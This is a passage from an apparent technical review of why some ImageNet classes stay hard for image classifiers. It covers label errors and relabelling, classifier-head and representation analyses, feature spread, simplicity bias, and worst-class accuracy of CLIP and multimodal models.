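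In the 2025 study, Volkov and colleagues found similar problems when they classified images by their nearest neighbours, the most similar images in a labelled reference set. Pictures of docks often contain many other ImageNet objects. Accuracy on "bighorn" suffers because the class "ram" contains both domestic sheep and wild bighorns. The training images for "canoe" show canoes and other boats, while all its validation images show kayaks. Kisel and colleagues had found that OpenCLIP's accuracy on "canoe" rose from 48% to 100% when they changed the written class name to "kayak".

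ImageNet's animal classes contain many plain labelling errors. An expert who relabelled four classes from the weasel family for Kisel and colleagues found that the original labels were correct for 68% of "mink" pictures, 44% of "weasel" pictures, 32% of "polecat" pictures and 2% of "black-footed ferret" pictures. Of the 50 "black-footed ferret" pictures, 80% showed domestic ferrets, which have no ImageNet class of their own. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) examined all 269 wild-animal classes with ecologists and judged 11.5% to be unclearly defined and 11.9% to overlap with other classes.

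Errors like these don't always lower a network's score, because the training labels often contain the same mistakes. In Guo's counts, one ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of the validation images, and 28% of those had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of all validation images. Its predictions therefore differed from about 63% of the wrong labels (0.25 × 28 / 11.1) and matched the other 37%. A class full of wrong labels can have high accuracy if the errors are consistent, so checking only the low-accuracy classes won't find all the badly labelled ones.

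### How reliable the new labels are

Relabelling also introduces its own errors and choices. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier corrections of ImageNet and found that 57.2% of the validation images had been checked by more than one study. All of those studies agreed on the labels for only 33% of the whole validation set.

For ReImageNet, a 2026 set of labels by Volkov and colleagues, seven trained annotators worked through related classes together and rewrote unclear definitions as they went. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of images showed no ImageNet class. They also found that 33.3% of images needed several labels, compared with only 14.9% in ReaL. Guo compared the two sets on whether the original label is acceptable and found that they agree on 86% of images. By that test, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong under ReImageNet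 and 15.7% under ReaL. Because the sets disagree this often, the worst class could easily change depending on which one a researcher uses.

An earlier stage of the same project shows how hard it is to label images correctly, even with careful work. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 625 classes, then rechecked difficult images whose new labels did not include the original one. Where OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, annotators accepted its answer or added it to theirs in about half the cases.

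Another approach is to discard the doubtful images. In their 2025 study, Volkov and colleagues used a "Cleaner" validation set that kept about 73% of the original images, leaving out those on which annotators had disagreed. SigLIP 2's accuracy rose from 85.0% to 92.9%, but they warn against comparing the two figures directly, because images that people agree on are probably easier for models as well. Discarding images also makes class-level results less precise. The average class keeps only 36 or 37 images, and ambiguous classes probably keep fewer, which would make the intervals widest for the classes whose labels most needed cleaning.

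Multi-label scoring could also inflate a model's accuracy, since any of six answers counts as correct for a picture with six labels. On ReImageNet this hardly affects the average. EVA-02 scores 91.5% on images with one label and 92.3% on those with six or more, and Volkov and colleagues suggest that the greater difficulty of crowded scenes offsets the advantage. They don't report whether the same holds within individual classes.

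Many of the images that every model gets wrong are mislabelled. Guo ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet and found 1,892 validation images that all of them misclassified. Among those with a clear verdict in ReImageNet, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% showed a single object with a correct label. Guo counted images rather than classes, so the shares may differ for the hardest classes. He recommends that developers report accuracy on corrected labels next to the original figure. For worst-class accuracy, that would mean reporting the corrected 45% beside the original 16%.

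## Why some classes stay hard when all have equal training data

Even with corrected labels, ResNet-50's accuracy on its best and worst ImageNet classes differs by 55 points, a gap too large for chance or unequal class sizes to explain. The cause could lie in the representation, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, or in the classifier head, which turns those features into a score for each class. The head is a single layer that can be retrained on its own with little compute, while fixing a poor representation requires retraining most of the network. Cui and colleagues tried to find out which part was responsible, starting from what researchers already knew about long-tailed data.

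### The classifier head on long-tailed data

The head stores one list of weights, or weight vector, for each class. For an image with features $z$, the score of class $c$ is

$$w_c\cdot z + b_c = \lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta_c + b_c ,$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the class's weight vector and the features, and $b_c$ is a constant for the class. The length of the vector, $\lVert w_c\rVert$, is also called its norm. If two classes point equally well towards an image, the class with the longer vector gets the higher score, so a head with unequal norms favours some classes.

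On long-tailed data the norms are very unequal. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) found in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* that classes with more training images in ImageNet-LT have longer vectors. They then froze the representation, reset the head and retrained it for ten passes, drawing every class equally often. For comparison, they also retrained the whole network.

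| ImageNet-LT, ResNeXt-50 | Many | Medium | Few | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Head retrained | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |
| Whole network retrained | 55.4% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 46.3% |

Retraining the head while keeping the features fixed made the norms nearly equal and more than tripled accuracy on the Few group. The features must therefore have contained information about rare classes that the original head did not use. Kang and colleagues got almost the same overall accuracy, 49.4%, without retraining, by dividing each weight vector by a power of its norm. Even here, the head is only part of the problem, since accuracy on the Many and Few groups still differs by 34 points after retraining.

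### Four tests on balanced ImageNet

Cui and colleagues first measured the norms for a network trained on the full, balanced ImageNet and found them about the same for easy and hard classes. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* reports the same for another ResNet-50. Unequal norms therefore can't explain the accuracy gap, and equalizing them, which works well on ImageNet-LT, would change little.

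The second test looked at directions. If the weight vectors of hard classes pointed almost the same way as those of other classes, the head would have trouble telling them apart. For each class, Cui and colleagues averaged the cosine of the angle to every class:

$$\text{CMA}(i)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\frac{w_i\cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert} .$$

A lower value means larger angles. Most hard classes had lower values than easy ones, so their vectors were farther from the rest on average. If crowding in the head made these classes hard, their vectors would be closer to the rest. Cui and colleagues suggest that training pushes apart the vectors of two easily confused classes but fails to separate the features of their images.

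However, a class's average cosine with the other classes is a weak test of crowding. With 1,000 classes, a cosine of 0.9 with a single lookalike adds only 0.0009 to that average, so "screen" could have a large mean angle and still lie very close to "monitor".

The other two tests avoid this problem because they replace the learned head. In the third, Cui and colleagues classified each test image by a vote among the 20 training images with the most similar features. The large differences between classes remained, so a badly fitted head cannot be the only cause. However, the vote has its own bias, because an image between a tightly clustered class and a spread-out one will tend to have more neighbours from the tight cluster.

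The fourth test used networks with a fixed head whose weight vectors all had the same length and the same angle to one another. With three classes, the vectors are 120 degrees apart. With 1,000, the cosine between any two is $-1/999$, so the angle is just over 90 degrees. The head can't favour any class during training, and only the representation can adapt. The differences between classes were again extreme, with both ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

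The last two tests have different weaknesses but lead to the same conclusion, which is good evidence that the head is not the main cause. However, Cui and colleagues plot both results as curves of class accuracy without averages for the three tiers, so a fixed head could still have narrowed the gap by a few points.

Their reweighting results fit this conclusion. When they gave hard ImageNet classes more weight in training, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4% on the hard tier but fell from 93.1% to 91.7% on the easy tier, and overall accuracy fell from 77.8% to 77.6%. In contrast, retraining the head had raised overall accuracy by five points on ImageNet-LT. Balanced data seems to leave much less unused information for such a correction to recover.

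Cui and colleagues conclude that the representation is "problematic", but testing it with a nearest-neighbour vote and a fixed head can't show whether a better one was possible. Both would fail on classes with overlapping labels, such as "screen" and "monitor", even with ideal features.

### Prediction bias

To explain how the representation goes wrong, Cui and colleagues measure how much probability each class receives from images of other classes. They call this model prediction bias. Let $p_c(x_i)$ be the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for image $i$, whose true class is $y_i$. The probability that class $c$ receives from other classes' images and from its own is

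$$B_c=\sum_{i:\,y_i\ne c}p_c(x_i),\qquad R_c=\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}p_c(x_i).$$

The prediction bias $B_c$ works like a count of false alarms, except that an image the network gives a 30% chance of being a cat adds 0.3 to the bias for cats. Similarly, $R_c$ works like a count of correct answers.

At the end of training, the two sums are tied together. For a single image, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of class $c$ is $p_c(x_i)-1$ if the image belongs to $c$ and $p_c(x_i)$ if it doesn't. The constant $b_c$ enters the score of class $c$ for every image, so the slope of the total loss with respect to $b_c$ is the sum of these terms. With $N_c$ training images in the class,

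$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_c}=B_c+R_c-N_c .$$

Training has converged when the slopes are zero, and then

$$B_c+R_c=N_c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{R_c}{N_c}=1-\frac{B_c}{N_c}.$$

The ratio $R_c/N_c$ is the average probability the network assigns to the correct label in class $c$. It matches the class's accuracy if the network's probabilities are reliable for that class, as Cui and colleagues assume. In practice the identity is approximate, because training may stop early and often includes a penalty on large weights.

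The same bias can go with high or low accuracy, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a long-tailed dataset has one common class with 500 images and four rare classes with 25 each. The probabilities that the model assigns to the common class add up to 10 over the images of each rare class. The probabilities it assigns to each rare class also add up to 10 over the common class's images. Now suppose a balanced dataset has five classes of 100 images each, with the same totals between one hard class and each of the other four.

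| Class | Training images | Bias $B_c$ | Correct $R_c$ | Average probability of correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed, common | 500 | 40 | 460 | 92% |
| Long-tailed, each rare class | 25 | 10 | 15 | 60% |
| Balanced, hard | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Balanced, each other class | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% |

The common class and the hard class both have a bias of 40, which is 8% of the common class's images but 40% of the hard class's. A class with many images can therefore receive a lot of wrong probability and still do well. On balanced data, however, the class with the highest bias must have the lowest average probability.

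Cui and colleagues found this reversal in real networks. On ImageNet-LT, the networks gave extra probability to the common classes for images from all three frequency groups. On balanced ImageNet, they showed little bias for images from the easy tier, but a clear bias towards other hard classes for images from the hard tier. Most of the accuracy loss on ImageNet therefore seems to come from confusion among the hard classes.

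### What the identity leaves open

Cui and colleagues also argue that, for hard classes, learning from false positives overwhelms learning from true positives, which makes training difficult and accuracy low. The identity does not establish this causal claim. Because the probabilities for each image add up to one, $N_c-R_c$ is exactly the total probability that the model assigns to other classes on class $c$'s own images. At convergence, this outgoing error equals the incoming error, which is the total probability that the model assigns to class $c$ on images of other classes. The two would be equal whether the incoming errors caused the outgoing ones, the outgoing errors caused the incoming ones, or some classes simply looked alike.

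An experiment by Pukowski and Osmani shows that false alarms don't by themselves lower a class's recall. When they gave hard classes a larger share of the training images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the networks predicted those classes more often. Both correct predictions and false alarms increased, so recall rose while precision fell. This is consistent with the identity, because a larger $N_c$ allows both sums to grow.

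Another limit of the identity is that it describes training images, while the gap that matters is on test images. If a network fits its training images perfectly, the bias is close to zero for every class and can't explain why test accuracy differs. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-100 that learned an easy group of images faster than a hard one but reached 100% training accuracy on both. Its test accuracy was still clearly lower on the hard group. At least in that case, the gap came from poorer generalisation on the hard images.

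### Hard classes have more varied features

A likely reason models generalise poorly on some classes is that the images in those classes vary more. Cui and colleagues found that the features of a trained ResNet-50 vary more within hard ImageNet classes than within easy ones. When every class has the same number of images, a varied class such as velvet has fewer examples of each kind of picture. They describe this as an imbalance in diversity rather than in class size.

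Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, work out why spread should matter in a simple case with two classes and a straight boundary between them. If both class centres lie at distance $d$ from the boundary, and the images of class $y$ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_y$ in the direction across the boundary, then

$$\text{error}_y = Q\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma_y}\right),$$

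where $Q(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. For $d=2$, a class with a standard deviation of 1 has an error of 2.3%, while a class with a standard deviation of 2 has an error of 15.9%. Variation along the boundary does no harm, so a very diverse class can still be easy if it differs from the others in the right direction. In simulations where the boundary was learned from examples, increasing the spread of one class greatly raised its own error and also raised the other's a little.

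Kaushik and colleagues then examined 11 networks trained on ImageNet. For each class, they measured the variance of the features along its main directions of variation and summarised the overall scale in one number. Classes with more spread tended to have lower accuracy, with an average correlation of -0.68 and a range from -0.56 for ResNet-18 to -0.77 for MLP-Mixer. How quickly the variance fell from one direction to the next had no correlation with accuracy. The average correlation implies that spread accounts for a little under half the variation in accuracy between classes, and Kaushik and colleagues call it only one of the factors.

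Some of that correlation could come from bad labels, because they measured spread and accuracy on the same validation images. A ferret mislabelled as a polecat increases the polecat class's spread and lowers its accuracy. Another of their tests measures spread on training images, which avoids this problem. In 98 of 110 comparisons between two networks, the classes with lower spread in one network than in the other were also significantly more accurate in it.

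*Delving into Semantic Scale Imbalance* found the opposite relationship on balanced CIFAR-10, where classes whose features occupy a smaller volume tended to have lower accuracy. The correlation was 0.54 for ResNet-18 and 0.58 for ResNet-34, rising to 0.79 and 0.81 when the measure also included the distance to other classes. Kaushik and colleagues report a correlation of -0.83 for ResNet-18 on the same dataset.

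The conflict may come from how the two studies measure spread. Total spread is the sum of the variances, while volume depends on their product. A class with variances of 100 and 1 in two directions has a sum of 101 and a product of 100. A class with variances of 20 and 20 has a sum of 40 and a product of 400, so it has less total spread but more volume. The choice of images also matters. Kaushik and colleagues warn that features of training images can mislead, because a network that fits those images perfectly may squeeze each class almost to a point. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* finds that this doesn't happen on ImageNet. Until someone compares the measures on the same features, it is safe to say that hard classes have more total spread on ImageNet, but not that they are more diverse by every measure.

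Even on ImageNet, it is unclear whether widely spread features make a class hard or the reverse. The spread depends on both the images and the network, and a poor representation could scatter images that a better one would bring together. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* tracked a ResNet-50 through ordinary training and found that the difference in spread between easy and hard classes kept widening, so training produces at least part of that difference. The paper also derives a bound on error from feature spread.

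### The effect of pre-training

If a poor representation makes some classes hard, improving it should help those classes. Cui and colleagues tested this with masked pre-training, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images. This step uses no class labels and trains no classifier head, so its only effect on later training is to provide a better starting representation. They compared a pre-trained ViT-B with one trained from scratch for 300 passes over the training data.

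| ViT-B on ImageNet | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 300 passes | 94.3% | 84.3% | 64.8% | 81.1% |
| Masked pre-training, then 100 passes | 95.4% | 86.6% | 68.9% | 83.6% |
| Gain in points | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 2.5 |

The hard tier gained almost four times as many points as the easy tier, which supports the representation account. The longer run from scratch is the right baseline because longer training alone raised the hard tier from 59.6% to 64.8%.

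Pre-training seems to have improved the representation in general, and the hard classes benefited along with the rest. It removed about 12% of the errors on the hard tier, compared with 19% on the easy tier, though the hard tier had far more errors to remove. The hard tier also gained about 1.6 points for each point of overall accuracy, the same rate as between ResNet-50 and the pre-trained ViT-B.

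Not every kind of pre-training helps. In contrastive pre-training, a network learns to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. Starting a ResNet-50 from such a network changed accuracy by 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2 points on the easy, medium and hard tiers, all well within sampling error. Cui and colleagues used a different type of network for each pre-training method, so it's unclear whether the method or the network made the difference.

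### Simplicity bias

Training can also widen an existing gap. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, which is called simplicity bias. Bell and Sagun asked whether this leads a network to favour an easy group of images at the expense of a hard one, even when both groups are the same size.

They built their test from the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100. One pair, flowers and aquatic mammals, is easy to tell apart, while medium-sized mammals and carnivores are hard. Bell and Sagun joined the two pairs into one task with two labels, each covering one superclass from the easy pair and one from the hard pair. They compared the accuracy gap between the pairs when a network learned each pair separately, $\tilde d$, with the gap when it learned both together, $d$. The amplification factor is

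$$k=\frac{d}{\tilde d}.$$

For example, if the gap is 10 points with separate training and 12 with joint training, $k$ is 1.2. Bell and Sagun estimated $k$ from 30 such tasks for each type of network. For ResNet-18, $k$ was 1.19 ± 0.12, so joint training widened the gap by about a fifth. For LeNet, a much older and smaller network, $k$ was 0.84 ± 0.04. LeNet's smaller factor isn't much of an advantage, because the simple networks were inaccurate on everything, which limits how large the gap can be.

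The factor also varied with how ResNet-18 was trained. It peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then settled slightly above 1, so stopping early made the disparity worse. Wider networks had factors closer to 1. A penalty on how sharply the output changes with the input brought the factor below 1, while the usual penalty on large weights made almost no difference.

The evidence for amplification on CIFAR-100 is not very strong. If the ± 0.12 is a standard error, the estimated factor is only about 1.6 standard errors from 1, which would mean no amplification. Joining the pairs also lets the network confuse classes from different pairs. A network trained only on carnivores and medium-sized mammals never has to separate either from aquatic mammals, but the joint network may. Some of the wider gap could come from this extra confusion instead of a bias toward simple images.

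Bell and Sagun found similar effects in photographs of people and household objects. They trained a ResNet-18 to estimate age from face photographs in the FairFace dataset, with equal numbers of images and the same mix of ages for each race label, which records how annotators perceived a person's race. The network was least accurate on faces labelled Black, and all but one of the gaps between this group and the others were wider than predicted from separate training. For faces labelled white, however, the gaps were smaller than predicted. On Dollar Street, which contains pictures of household objects from around the world, joint training widened every gap between the lowest-income quarter of households and the others.

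### Which explanations compete

Simplicity bias is compatible with the representation account. An amplification factor of 1.19 means that about 84% of the gap under joint training ($1/1.19$) was already there when the network learned each group alone. Amplification can therefore widen a difference in difficulty, but something else has to create it. The estimate applies to groups of images within a task. It has no direct equivalent for a single ImageNet class, because a network can't learn to classify with only one class.

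Feature spread and prediction bias are also compatible explanations. If a class's features are spread out and overlap with those of other classes, the model will assign some probability to those classes on this class's images, and some to this class on theirs. Prediction bias measures this misassigned probability. Label overlap is consistent with this explanation, because images that fit two labels lie where the two classes meet.

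The disagreement is over why hard classes do badly on new images. Cui and colleagues argue that false positives during training reduce how much the model learns from a class's own images. The alternative explanation is that a varied class needs more examples than it has. If Cui and colleagues are right, duplicating a hard class's existing images should help, because the copies give the class more weight in training even though they add no information. If the alternative is right, only new images should help much.

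Pukowski and Osmani set aside part of CIFAR-100, then removed the easiest images from easy classes and enlarged the hard classes. When they added new images from the part they had set aside, the recall gap between easier and harder classes shrank by about four points. When they added copies or blends of existing images, the change was smaller and often not statistically significant. On the full dataset, with no real images in reserve, adding the hardest images from an image generator reduced the gap from 16.5 to 13.8 points.

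On FairFace, Bell and Sagun found that showing the network existing images of the weakest group twice as often narrowed the gaps between groups. Adding new images, to about 1.6 times the original number, narrowed them more. This favours a shortage of varied examples as the explanation, though not decisively.

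## CLIP on ImageNet: classes with zero accuracy behind a good average

The networks in the previous section learned ImageNet's classes from labelled ImageNet pictures. CLIP can sort the same pictures into the same 1,000 classes without that training, which is called zero-shot classification. It uses a short text about each class instead of a classifier head fitted to the classes, so accuracy on a class can be low because of the text's wording as well as the pictures.

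OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures paired with text from the web. The model has an image encoder $f_I$ and a text encoder $f_T$, two networks that turn a picture and a text into lists of numbers of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for mismatched ones. To classify a picture $x$, a user writes a prompt $t_i$ for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP returns the class whose prompt is most similar to the picture:

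$$\hat y = \arg\max_i\ \text{sim}(x,t_i),\qquad \text{sim}(x,t_i)=\frac{f_I(x)\cdot f_T(t_i)}{\lVert f_I(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(t_i)\rVert} .$$

The prompt's list of numbers replaces the class's weight vector. Dividing by the lengths prevents classes from gaining an advantage from longer vectors, which common classes do on long-tailed data. Users can also combine the results of many prompts per class, such as "a blurry photo of a dog" and "a drawing of a dog", in a prompt ensemble.

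### Prompts that raise the average and lower the tail

Shao and colleagues compared several kinds of prompt on two sizes of CLIP, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14. The last row of the table shows their own method, CPE.

| Prompts | B/16, overall | B/16, worst 10 | B/16, worst 100 | L/14, overall | L/14, worst 10 | L/14, worst 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 64.1% | 0% | 14.7% | 71.6% | 0.6% | 21.3% |
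| "A photo of a ..." | 66.8% | 3.2% | 20.9% | 73.5% | 2.8% | 26.4% |
| Ensemble of 80 templates | 68.2% | 1.2% | 21.3% | 75.4% | 3.2% | 29.6% |
| Descriptions of every class | 67.9% | 2.6% | 22.2% | 74.9% | 4.0% | 29.0% |
| CPE | 67.7% | 5.2% | 24.0% | 75.0% | 5.2% | 30.3% |

With bare class names, the smaller model classifies almost two thirds of the ImageNet validation images correctly but none of the 500 images in its ten worst classes.

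The ensemble raises overall accuracy by 1.5 points over the single template, so a developer choosing prompts by overall accuracy would pick it. But on the smaller model, it lowers accuracy on the worst 10 classes from 3.2% to 1.2%, or from 16 correct images to 6. The worst 20 and worst 50 classes also lose accuracy, while the worst 100 gain slightly, so the loss is limited to the weakest few dozen classes.

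With the larger model, however, the ensemble raises both overall and worst-10 accuracy. The difference of ten images is also small, and the ten worst classes may differ between the two kinds of prompt. The results show that overall and worst-10 accuracy can move in opposite directions, but not that ensembles usually harm weak classes.

### The class-wise matching margin

To find the weak classes, Shao and colleagues measure how easily CLIP confuses each class with another. They first compute the similarity between every picture of class $i$ and the prompts of all classes. Averaging over the $|C_i|$ pictures of the class gives one number for each prompt $j$:

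$$H_{ij}=\frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{x\in C_i}\text{sim}(x,t_j).$$

The class-wise matching margin is the average similarity to the right prompt minus the average similarity to the most confusing wrong one:

$$\text{CMM}_i = H_{ii}-\max_{j\ne i}H_{ij} .$$

Suppose pictures labelled "screen" have an average similarity of 0.27 to the prompt for "screen", 0.29 to the one for "monitor" and 0.18 to the one for "ostrich". The margin is then 0.27 − 0.29 = −0.02, and CLIP will probably label most of these pictures "monitor". Unlike accuracy, the margin also measures how far the average similarity to the correct prompt is above or below that to the closest wrong one.

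Because the margin uses averages, it can miss a class whose errors are spread over several other classes. Suppose every picture of a class has a similarity of 0.25 to its own prompt. Half the pictures have a similarity of 0.27 to wrong prompt A and 0.21 to wrong prompt B, and the other half have the reverse. CLIP misclassifies every picture, but A and B each average 0.24, so the margin is +0.01.

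The margin can also be used to rate whole templates. For each of more than 200 templates, Shao and colleagues averaged the lowest 10% of class margins. On most of their datasets, templates with a higher average also had higher accuracy on the worst classes.

### Finding weak classes without labels

The formula needs the true label of every picture, which a zero-shot user doesn't have, so Shao and colleagues group the pictures by CLIP's predictions instead. The "screen" group, for example, contains every picture that CLIP classifies as a screen.

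CLIP puts a picture in group $i$ only if prompt $i$ is the most similar one, so within the group $H_{ii}$ is at least as large as every other $H_{ij}$, and the label-free margin can't be negative. It measures how closely the other prompts compete with prompt $i$ on the pictures CLIP assigns to class $i$, whereas the original margin measures this on the pictures that truly belong to the class. The two margins probably agree for a class with a close lookalike, because CLIP will assign some pictures to the class by a small margin and misassign others to the lookalike by a small margin.

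They can differ greatly for the classes that matter most. If a class has zero accuracy, every picture in its group belongs to another class. If CLIP never predicts the class, the group is empty and the margin is undefined.

*Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows how unevenly CLIP labels ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. CLIP assigned more than 3,500 of them to one class, about three times as many as that class contains. Most of the ten classes that CLIP predicted least often closely resemble other classes. If images are grouped by predicted class, the groups for the most easily confused classes are therefore likely to be small, and the groups for the most frequently predicted classes are likely to contain many images from other classes.

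### From the margin to better prompts

CPE, short for CMM-based prompt ensemble, uses the label-free margin in two ways. It first selects the 10% of classes with the lowest margins, or 100 classes on ImageNet. GPT-3, an early large language model, writes several descriptions of what each of these classes looks like, and the average similarity to the descriptions replaces the similarity to the plain prompt. CPE then gives each template $t$ a weight based on $m_t$, its average margin on the weakest classes:

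$$w_t=\frac{e^{m_t}}{\sum_s e^{m_s}} .$$

It discards templates whose weights fall below the median, such as "satellite photo of a ...", which does not fit most ImageNet pictures.

The worst-10 accuracy of 5.2% on the smaller model means 26 correct images out of 500, compared with none for bare class names and 16 for the single template. CPE classifies 132 more images correctly than the ensemble in the worst 100 classes but 412 fewer in the other 900, so overall accuracy falls by about half a point.

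Almost all of the improvement comes from the descriptions. Worst-10 accuracy is 1.6% without them, barely above the plain ensemble's, but still 5.0% without the selection of templates. The weights hardly matter when margins are close, since a template with a margin 0.02 higher than another's gets a weight only 2% larger.

Despite its flaws, the label-free margin seems to pick useful classes. When Shao and colleagues varied the number of classes with extra descriptions, accuracy on the worst classes rose until about 30% of all classes had them, then stopped improving or fell. They suggest that better descriptions of strong classes lead CLIP to assign images from weak classes to strong ones.

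They also tested CPE on eleven other datasets, including CIFAR-100 and collections of cars, flowers, food and satellite images. With ViT-B/16, average worst-class accuracy was 2.4% with bare class names, 5.8% with the single template, 10.1% with the ensemble and 12.5% with CPE. The ensemble and CPE had almost the same average overall accuracy, at 65.7% and 65.9%. On these datasets, going from the single template to the ensemble raised both worst-class and overall accuracy on average.

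Worst-class accuracy averages 12.5% but varies widely between datasets. On six of the eleven, the worst class has 0% accuracy under both the ensemble and CPE. On the flowers dataset, the ten worst classes all have 0% accuracy, although overall accuracy is 71.6%. CPE raises worst-class accuracy on Food101 from 37.6% to 54.4%, which accounts for almost two thirds of its net gain, but lowers it on Caltech101 from 17.2% to 8.6%.

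With the larger model, ViT-L/14, average worst-class accuracy rises only from 15.3% to 15.6%, and even that comparison is doubtful. The model's worst-10 accuracy on CIFAR-100 equals its overall accuracy (95.6% for the ensemble), which suggests that the results reported for CIFAR-100 come from a dataset with only ten classes.

### CLIP's difficulty tiers

Cui and colleagues tested other versions of CLIP on ImageNet and found the same pattern. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, CLIP scored 84.3% on the easy third of the classes, 61.8% on the medium third and 33.4% on the hard third. Its accuracy was 100% on its best class and zero on its worst. The easy and hard thirds were 51 points apart, compared with 34 points for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. Part of the difference may come from patterns in how ImageNet was labelled, which the ImageNet-trained network could learn and CLIP could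 not.

The tiers for CLIP are based on the ResNet-50 version's accuracies, so by the formula used earlier, chance accounts for three or four points of the 51-point gap between the easy and hard tiers. With a ResNet-101 encoder and the same tiers, the accuracies were 83.6%, 63.1% and 40.3% from easiest to hardest, and the worst class was still at zero. The hard tier gained seven points and the easy tier lost almost one, as expected if part of the original ranking was luck.

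Cui and colleagues also used the image generator Stable Diffusion as a classifier. Like CLIP, it works from prompts. A diffusion classifier adds noise to a picture and checks which class's prompt best helps the generator predict that noise. Its accuracy on the worst class of CIFAR-100 was 11%. Shao and colleagues got similar results from CLIP ViT-B/16 on the same dataset, with 13% for the single template and 10% for the ensemble.

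### Rare concepts and unfamiliar names

ImageNet has the same number of test images for every class, but some classes have more pictures on the web than others. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) estimated how often each ImageNet class appears in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They used a language model to list synonyms for each class name, searched for captions containing those synonyms, and used a second language model to remove false matches, such as "tiger shark" for "tiger".

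The number of captions per class was long-tailed, and OpenCLIP models trained on LAION tended to be more accurate on classes with more captions. CLIP, whose training data are private, had a similar pattern, with accuracy below 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake. GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images, also failed to recognise a night snake. Rarity may not be the only cause, since night snakes also look like some other snakes.

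A class's name affects its accuracy separately from how rare the class is. In LAION, "ATM" is ten times as common as "cash machine", the name in ImageNet's class list. Replacing each class name with its most common synonym improved accuracy more than hand-written prompts did across nine datasets. The change involves no new pictures or training, so the accuracy it recovered must have been lost because of the wording.

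Scientific names are an extreme case. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports 3% accuracy for CLIP on iNaturalist, where the class names are in Latin. Replacing each name with visual attributes chosen using a few pictures of the class raised accuracy only to 7.25%. This is a weak test of how much the names matter, because most of the roughly 600 available attributes were meant for describing people.

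Better class names also help newer models of the same type. In their 2025 study, Volkov and colleagues compared ImageNet's original names, used alone, with revised names in a small prompt ensemble. The change raised accuracy from 69.8% to 77.0% for the largest CLIP model and from 81.1% to 85.0% for SigLIP 2, removing between a fifth and a quarter of each model's errors.

They also classified pictures with SigLIP 2 by comparing them with labelled training pictures instead of text. This was 30 to 50 points more accurate for many classes, but text was better by a similar amount for many others. Where the training pictures worked better, the image features were evidently good enough, and the errors came from matching them to text. Both figures use the best settings for each class, chosen with the validation labels, so the true differences are probably smaller.

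### Multimodal models of 2025 and 2026

Kisel and colleagues (2026) gave several multimodal language models, which accept pictures and answer in words, the full list of 1,000 ImageNet class names and asked for the one that fitted each picture. They report accuracy by class for four animals of the weasel family, under both the original labels and an expert's corrections. The table shows two of them. "Domestic ferret" is their new name for the class "black-footed ferret", whose pictures mostly show domestic ferrets.

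| Model | Polecat, original labels | Polecat, corrected | Domestic ferret, original labels | Domestic ferret, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 0% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0% | 4% | 42% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 18% | 92% | 100% |
| SigLIP 2 | 34% | 79% | 78% | 91% |
| EVA-02 | 60% | 82% | 74% | 60% |

Some recent models therefore still have classes with zero accuracy, and correcting the labels doesn't always remove them. Only 28 images are polecats under the corrected labels, so a model that scores zero on them could still have a true accuracy of up to 12%. Kisel and colleagues also picked these four classes because they had known problems. The results don't show how many of the other 996 classes are at zero. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

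The class name can explain part of the failure on polecats. "Polecat" can also mean a skunk, and the European polecat, the ancestor of the domestic ferret, looks very much like a ferret. InternVL3.5 recognises every ferret and no polecat, which is consistent with it labelling both animals as ferrets. But SigLIP 2 recognised 79% of the polecats using the same list of names, so the name alone doesn't make the class impossible to recognise.

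Some zeros may come from the format of the test. Multimodal models sometimes give an answer that isn't on the list of classes, which counts as an error. LLaVA-OneVision did this for 27% of the images in the 625 classes that Kisel and colleagues relabelled. Its overall accuracy on those images rose from 43.4% to 62.0% when it could answer freely and a text encoder matched each answer to the nearest class name.

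The order of the pictures also affects measured accuracy. Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten pictures per request. Accuracy was 75.8% when the classes were mixed and 86.0% when all ten pictures came from the same class, because the model often gave the whole batch one label. Testing one class at a time would therefore overstate per-class accuracy.

Multimodal models also have different weak classes from networks trained on ImageNet. Kisel and colleagues ranked the classes by each model's accuracy and found that the rankings for ImageNet-trained networks agreed more with one another than with those for multimodal models. Difficulty tiers based on a ResNet-50 would therefore miss some classes on which a multimodal model fails.

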